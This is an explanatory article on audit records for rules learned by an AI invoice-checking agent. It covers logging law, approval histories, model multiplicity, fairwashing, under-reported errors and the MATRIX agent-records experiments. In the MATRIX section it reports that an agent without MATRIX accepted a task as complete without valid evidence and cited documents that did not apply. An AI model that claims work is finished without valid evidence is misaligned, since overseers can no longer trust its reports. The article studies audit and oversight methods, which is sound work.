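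GDPR Article 22 allows fully automated decisions in some cases, such as when a contract makes them necessary or the person has given explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

None of these provisions requires a company to record where each learned rule came from. Article 12 requires logs of events but, as Yue Zhao and colleagues note, doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company might comply by logging inputs, outputs and faults without recording which failures led to R17. Article 14 is about effective human oversight, which a list of approvals doesn't establish. Under Article 86, the company might have to explain that R17 influenced a decision, but not who proposed R17 or which invoices prompted it.

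The invoice agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules, because Annex III does not list checking suppliers' invoices. Article 22 could matter to a sole trader, such as the owner of the Norwegian design studio, if the agent rejected her invoice with no human involvement. She would also have to show that the rejection affected her significantly, which may be difficult if the company pays a week later.

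Even for high-risk systems, logs may not last long enough. Zhang cites a six-month minimum retention period under Article 19 of the AI Act. If that were the only rule, the company could delete a log from June 2026 at the end of December, months before the tax office asked about J1. Tax law may require the company to keep the invoice longer, but not necessarily the agent's trace.

The details may change, since two standards on AI logging were close to completion in September 2026. For now, each company decides whether to record where its rules came from.

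### The name in the approver field

R17 let J1 through because its condition did not mention the seller named on the invoice. If the log contains only the approval, the head of accounts appears to have missed an obvious gap. A fuller log might contain these entries:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 5 March | The IT manager designs an approval screen that leaves out the seller named on each sample invoice |
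| 10 March | The head of accounts asks for the seller to appear |
| 12 March | The IT manager refuses to change the screen before the autumn |
| 13 March | The finance director orders R17 into use by the next evening |
| 14 March | The head of accounts approves R17 |

The head of accounts had asked for the information that would have revealed the problem, but could not change the screen or the deadline. This reduces their responsibility for the approval but doesn't remove all of it, since they could perhaps have refused to approve the rule. The auditor also has to find out whether refusing was a realistic option.

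Approval records tend to hide this kind of history because they name the person who made the final decision. To show who controlled the design, R17's record would need:

- a copy of what the approver saw, including warnings and any missing information
- the time available, and the number of other rules waiting for approval
- the approver's alternatives, such as rejecting the rule or asking for more tests
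- the names of those who designed the screen and set the test limits and deadline
- the approver's questions and objections, with the replies

The framework by Ojewale and colleagues covers some of this. It records who can change a system or return it to an earlier version, and who waived the usual controls. In their hospital example, doctors are formally responsible for checking the notes that an AI assistant drafts, but a vendor trained the assistant and the hospital's leadership approved its use. If follow-up appointments go missing, investigators need to know how often doctors accept the drafts almost unchanged. If nearly all doctors do, the cause is more likely to be a hospital-wide habit of approving drafts than one careless doctor.

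Asking for more approvals can make this worse. Yue Zhao and colleagues warn that approving every action separately may encourage people to trust the system too much, and suggest letting them approve well-defined batches instead. The head of accounts could approve one list of payments that gives the account and amount for each, and the auditor could still check every payment against that list.

A log cannot show what the approver understood, and Yue Zhao and colleagues say it cannot establish legal responsibility either. A court or an employer has to decide how much responsibility each person bears, using interviews and other evidence as well as the log.

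Responsibility is harder to trace when agents delegate work to other agents. Suppose the invoice agent asks a second agent to check the register, and that agent uses a tool from an outside supplier. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that no deployed standard for verifying such a chain of delegation was found, and that the AI Act does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. According to figures the paper cites, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys. Their logs may show which key was used but not which agent or person used it. The head of accounts may then be the only identifiable person in the record, and so the easiest to blame.

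Managers could use the fuller log to monitor staff, and approvers could add routine objections to protect themselves. Ojewale and colleagues warn against surveilling workers, and recommend limiting access to the logs and recording who reads them.

The IT manager in the example may also control the log that contains the refusal of 12 March. The head of accounts should therefore be able to add entries that IT cannot delete, and should receive a signed copy of each exchange. Otherwise, the IT manager may be able to delete the evidence that would explain the approval, and has a reason to do so.

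## Whether a complete record shows that behaviour is correct

Suppose the company keeps every kind of record described so far, and an outside auditor confirms that R17's record is accurate and has nothing missing. A manager might then argue:

1. R17's record is true and complete.
2. F1, F2 and F3, the cases it cites, were real failures.
3. R17 is the right lesson from them.
4. R17 controls what the agent does.
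5. Future invoices will resemble past ones.
6. So the system behaves correctly.

The auditor has confirmed only the first statement. The record could be true and complete even if the next four were all false. If all five are true, they support only the claim that the agent will correctly treat foreign suppliers with no domestic tax number. The conclusion is too broad, because the agent also decides invoices that R17 doesn't cover.

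### Accurate entries that mislead

A record can mislead even when no entry is missing or false. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) examines systems that declare one test for whether two records concern the same thing but apply a different one. In its worked example, a system declares that a legal rule stays the same as long as its content does, but the software issues a new identifier whenever the text changes. When one revision renumbers the rule's sections and another rewords a sentence, the software treats the original and the two revisions as three rules.

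Suppose the company reviews any rule that causes ten reported errors. Staff reword R17 twice without changing its meaning, and the software starts a new error count each time. R17 causes twelve errors, four under each wording, and is never reviewed, although no entry in the record is false.

An auditor can catch this by comparing the company's stated test with the way the software groups the records. But Case proves that a pass can become a fail when more history is found, even if the software and the records stay the same. For example, the auditor might accept R17 and R40 as separate rules, then learn from an old email that R40 is a reworded copy of R17. A pass also depends on the company having disclosed every mechanism that affects identity. The audit cannot prove that it has, though a later discovery can show that it hasn't.

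The clerk's corrections can also be wrong even when the record is accurate. For example, the correction for F2 would be wrong if its supplier had a domestic branch. A second person could check the corrections by deciding F1, F2 and F3 from the original documents without seeing the clerk's answers.

### Three rules from the same failures

Suppose F1, F2 and F3 were all in foreign currencies and for less than €1,000 (F1 was larger in the ripple-down example). The company, which uses the euro, could then have drawn three different lessons from them: exempt foreign suppliers from the tax-number check, exempt invoices in a foreign currency, or exempt invoices under €1,000.

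| Invoice with no domestic tax number | Exempt foreign suppliers | Exempt foreign currencies | Exempt amounts under €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, F2 and F3 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Austrian translator, €4,000 | Exempt | Reject | Reject |
| Domestic caterer, €300 | Reject | Reject | Exempt |
| Domestic broker, $5,000 | Reject | Exempt | Reject |

Each rule could have a true and complete record, with the same traces, corrections and approver. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several conclusions without favouring any. The first rule is right because the tax law depends on where the supplier is based, and the company has to learn that from the law.

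A test can distinguish the rules only if it includes an invoice on which they disagree. R17 matched six of the 40 held-out invoices in its original test. If all six were small foreign-currency invoices from foreign suppliers, each of the three rules would have scored six out of six.

A wrong rule can easily fit the failures by coincidence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the company's software stores 40 yes-or-no facts about each invoice that have nothing to do with tax, and each answer is equally likely. For each fact, the chance that all three failures share an answer is one in four, so about ten of these irrelevant facts will fit. If the rule must also exclude an invoice that the agent rightly rejected, about five will still fit. If it must exclude three such invoices, about one will.

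More invoices therefore help, but they help less when two facts usually occur together. If most foreign suppliers bill in a foreign currency, hundreds of ordinary invoices might not distinguish those two rules. The company then has to find or invent an invoice like the Austrian translator's.

### Choosing among models that fit equally well

Statistical models have the same problem on a larger scale. The models that perform almost as well as the best one form what researchers call the Rashomon set:

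L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L*

Here L(f) is the error of model f, L* is the lowest error, and ε is the tolerance. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports an experiment in which TreeFarms, a method for finding models in this set, produced about two million, and a small but varied selection of them gave a good estimate of how much the models disagreed. The company could use the same idea by having several people or language models each write a rule from F1, F2 and F3, then checking the invoices on which the rules differ.

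Models can also reach the same decision on different grounds, as the three invoice rules do for F1. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. People can read the difference in the text of readable rules, but for opaque models researchers have to infer it from estimates of each input's importance, which the paper cautions are not conclusive. According to earlier work that *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) summarises, models disagree most near the line between two decisions, and the disagreement disproportionately affects minority groups.

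One good reason to search among models that perform almost equally well is to find a less discriminatory one, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes. But a company can also search for the model that suits its interests. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested how far this could go. They trained thousands of plausible models, kept those whose error was within 1% of a standard model's, and counted the people for whom at least one of these models would reverse the decision.

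| Prediction | People tested | Reversible when only one error measure counts | Reversible with extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Rearrest within two years | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income above $50,000 | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Good or bad credit in Germany | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% |

The extra checks covered accuracy, calibration (whether predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) and fairness between groups. Different people may need different models to reverse their decisions, so the figures don't show that a single model could reverse nearly half of the German decisions. The figures still matter in an individual dispute, because the company needs only one model that gives the answer it wants.

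Chou and colleagues argue that this kind of selection would pass an audit even if the auditor had the training data and code, because the chosen model does come from that code and data and the auditor can't see the models the company discarded. A search plan filed in advance would expose the selection, but none of the 54 laws, guidance documents and standards they reviewed requires one.

The same thing could happen with R17. A language model could draft 50 versions, and the company could choose, from those that pass the test, the one that delays the most payments to small suppliers. The record would still cite real failures and a real test result. To prevent this, the company would have to decide beforehand how many drafts to test and how to choose among them.

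A convenient choice can also make a system look fair when it isn't. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, adapted CORELS, the search for optimal rule lists, to find readable lists that imitate an unfair opaque model but look fairer. Their program, LaundryML, minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λK

where disagreement is the share of cases on which the list differs from the model, β sets the weight on unfairness, and λK is the usual CORELS penalty for extra rules. Unfairness is the gap between two groups in the share who get a particular prediction, such as a high income.

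On income data, the selected list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had an unfairness of 0.058, compared with the model's 0.13. On reoffending data, it agreed on only 74.8% and had an unfairness of 0.080, compared with the model's 0.17. The second list imitates its model poorly, but an auditor who relied on the first could conclude that the model was less than half as unfair as it was. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) notes that, even without intent to deceive, developers can fit a model so closely to a fairness measure that it meets the measure without being fair.

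### Errors that leave no rule

A company must learn of a failure before it can write a rule from it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six filters between a failure and a public incident database. The harm must be detectable, somebody must recognise the AI system as its cause, a record must survive, and somebody must report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the failure must fall within its scope. Small differences at each stage multiply. If 90% of a group's failures pass each filter, 53% reach the database, but if 70% pass each one, only 12% do.

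In the invented example below, the company writes a rule once it has five reports of the same kind of error. All the reports are accurate.

| | Larger firms | Sole traders |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 800 | 200 |
| Wrong rejections | 40 (5%) | 30 (15%) |
| Share of errors that suppliers report | 50% | 10% |
| Reports | 20 | 3 |
| New rule | Yes | No |
| Wrong rejections in the next 1,000 invoices | 4 (0.5%) | 30 (15%) |
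| Reports from those invoices | 2 | 3 |

Reports fall by 78%, from 23 to five, while errors fall by only 51%, from 70 to 34. The ratio of sole traders' error rate to that of larger firms rises from three before the new rule to 30 after it. Every rule in the store can still have a perfect record, because the missing rule has no record to inspect.

The first set of reports even makes sole traders look well treated, since they send 20% of the invoices and only 13% of the reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show what the company would need to correct this impression. They define a group's report-to-incidence ratio as its number of reports divided by its number of harmful events. The group's true risk relative to the average is then

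(share of reports / share of population) ÷ (group's report-to-incidence ratio / overall ratio)

For sole traders, the first part is 0.13/0.20, or 0.65. Their report-to-incidence ratio is 3/30 and the overall ratio is 23/70, so the second part is 0.30. The result is 2.14, meaning sole traders' error rate is just over twice the average (15% against 7%). But the company can't do this calculation from reports alone, because it can't tell from them how many errors went unreported.

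Dai and colleagues show that a limit on over-reporting can be enough. If a group's ratio is at most 1.25 times the average, and its share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of the population, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average. In tests on vaccine and mortgage data, their method found groups already known to experience more harm. But it looks for groups over-represented among reports, so it would miss the sole traders.

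In practice, people also report some problems more than others. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) studied residents' reports of local problems in New York City and Chicago. It found that people reported incidents at substantially higher rates when they were more hazardous, and concluded that cities allocate services inequitably if they rely on reports alone. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that its sources are more likely to cover sudden, legally visible events. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report.

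The company should therefore check a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody complained about. In a sample of 100 invoices from sole traders, it would expect to find about 15 wrong rejections.

### MATRIX and its failed transfer test

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) tests how a correct outcome differs from a well-documented one. It describes MATRIX, a program that keeps records of a language-model agent's work. The model interprets documents and proposes actions. MATRIX records which policies and facts each decision relied on, checks the evidence that a task is finished, and tracks which work depends on which policy.

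In several experiments, agents with and without MATRIX reached the same outcome but differed in the evidence behind it.

| Experiment | Shared outcome | Without MATRIX | With MATRIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose an action under company policy, 15 runs | Expected action every time | 6 runs cited documents that did not apply | None did |
| Plan the approval of a supplier, 3 runs | Expected final state | A required reference stayed missing | The model added it before any task began |
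| Carry out six approval tasks, 3 runs | Agent claimed completion | Accepted one task without valid evidence every time | Required a second attempt and checked it every time |
| Respond to a policy change, 3 runs | Work up to date | Repeated 18 tasks | Repeated 3 tasks |

In the policy experiment, both versions received the relevant documents, but the version without MATRIX also cited other documents, including a research note with no authority. MATRIX used 21 model calls for its decisions and the other version used 15, so the additional checking may explain some of the improvement. A variant that ran the full check on every case, including harmless ones, relied on an irrelevant exception in two runs. MATRIX recorded this mistake accurately, so an accurate record does not show that the judgement was sound.

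The policy change affected the evidence for only one of the six tasks. MATRIX used its dependency records to find that task and repeated it once per run. The comparison system had no such records, so it repeated all six to be safe. The sixfold saving applies to this one change. Salas announced the change to both systems, so the experiment doesn't show whether either would have detected it.

Another experiment combined these controls in a session too long for the model's memory limit. MATRIX completed every check, but a summary written by the model preserved the current state equally well. In an earlier memory test, a model recovered the right information in all 40 runs when using MATRIX's records, and in 0 to 7 of 40 when using compressed summaries. Later tests did not establish that MATRIX is generally more accurate.

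Salas also added a completeness rule to MATRIX, which blocks a decision and refers it to a person if a required type of policy document is missing. In 12 runs with a document missing, the model produced no request for help, and the rule forced a referral every time. The rule wrongly blocked none of 120 runs with complete documents, but those runs repeated only 12 cases, which Salas wrote and added after seeing the first result.

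The rule then failed on cases from a different source. Language models working separately from the rule's design prepared 30 sets of documents, and other models judged whether each set was complete. The rule blocked all 23 incomplete sets (a sensitivity of 1.00) but also all seven complete ones (a specificity of zero). Its accuracy of 77% was therefore just the share of sets that were incomplete. After a repair, it let through three of 20 complete sets in a further test.

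The rule blocked all seven complete sets. Seven is a small sample, but a rule that admitted more than about 35% of such sets would have had less than a 5% chance of blocking all seven. The rule's requirements were documented and it alone determined the decision, but it was still wrong for the new cases.

The favourable results also call for caution because Salas wrote the main test cases, mostly used one small language model, and repeated the same few cases instead of sampling many. The experiments show that the mechanisms can work as designed, but Salas doesn't claim they show how often MATRIX would help a real company.

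R17 could also fail on future invoices if tax law changes or suppliers adapt to the rule. For example, a domestic supplier who learns of R17 might set up a foreign address to avoid the tax-number check.

### What provenance contributes

Provenance is still useful. R17's record lets the company trace the effects of a mistake about F2 and rerun the cited cases after an edit. Anyone who reads the three traces can also see that all the invoices were small and in foreign currencies. Records make it easy to spot a rule that cites no failures, or one whose cited failures all turn out to be correct decisions. Problems like these are a good reason to doubt a rule, though finding none is only a weak reason to trust it.

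The company could also answer some of the objections by keeping better records. A search plan and a list of rejected drafts would show whether it chose a convenient version of R17. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated versions of deployed models for the same reason the company keeps old versions of R17. The record provides a starting point for gathering further evidence on each step in the manager's argument.

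| Claim | What the record provides | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The record is true and complete | Entries to compare with other sources | Independent records of the same events, and a check of how the software identifies rules |
| The cited cases were failures | The traces and corrections | A second decision by someone who has not seen the first |
| The rule is the right lesson | The rule's condition, and failures to rerun | The relevant law, and cases on which rival rules disagree |
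| The rule controls behaviour | The exact wording the agent received | Runs with the rule removed and reversed |
| Future cases resemble past ones | Dates and details of earlier cases | New cases from people who did not write the rule, and repeat tests after changes in law or suppliers |
| The whole system behaves correctly | The rules in force and the decisions they affected | A random sample of all decisions, with results for each type of supplier |

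If the company can run only one of these checks, it should choose the random sample, which measures errors directly whichever claim is false. If the sample showed that 15% of sole traders' invoices go wrong, the company could use the traces to investigate why.
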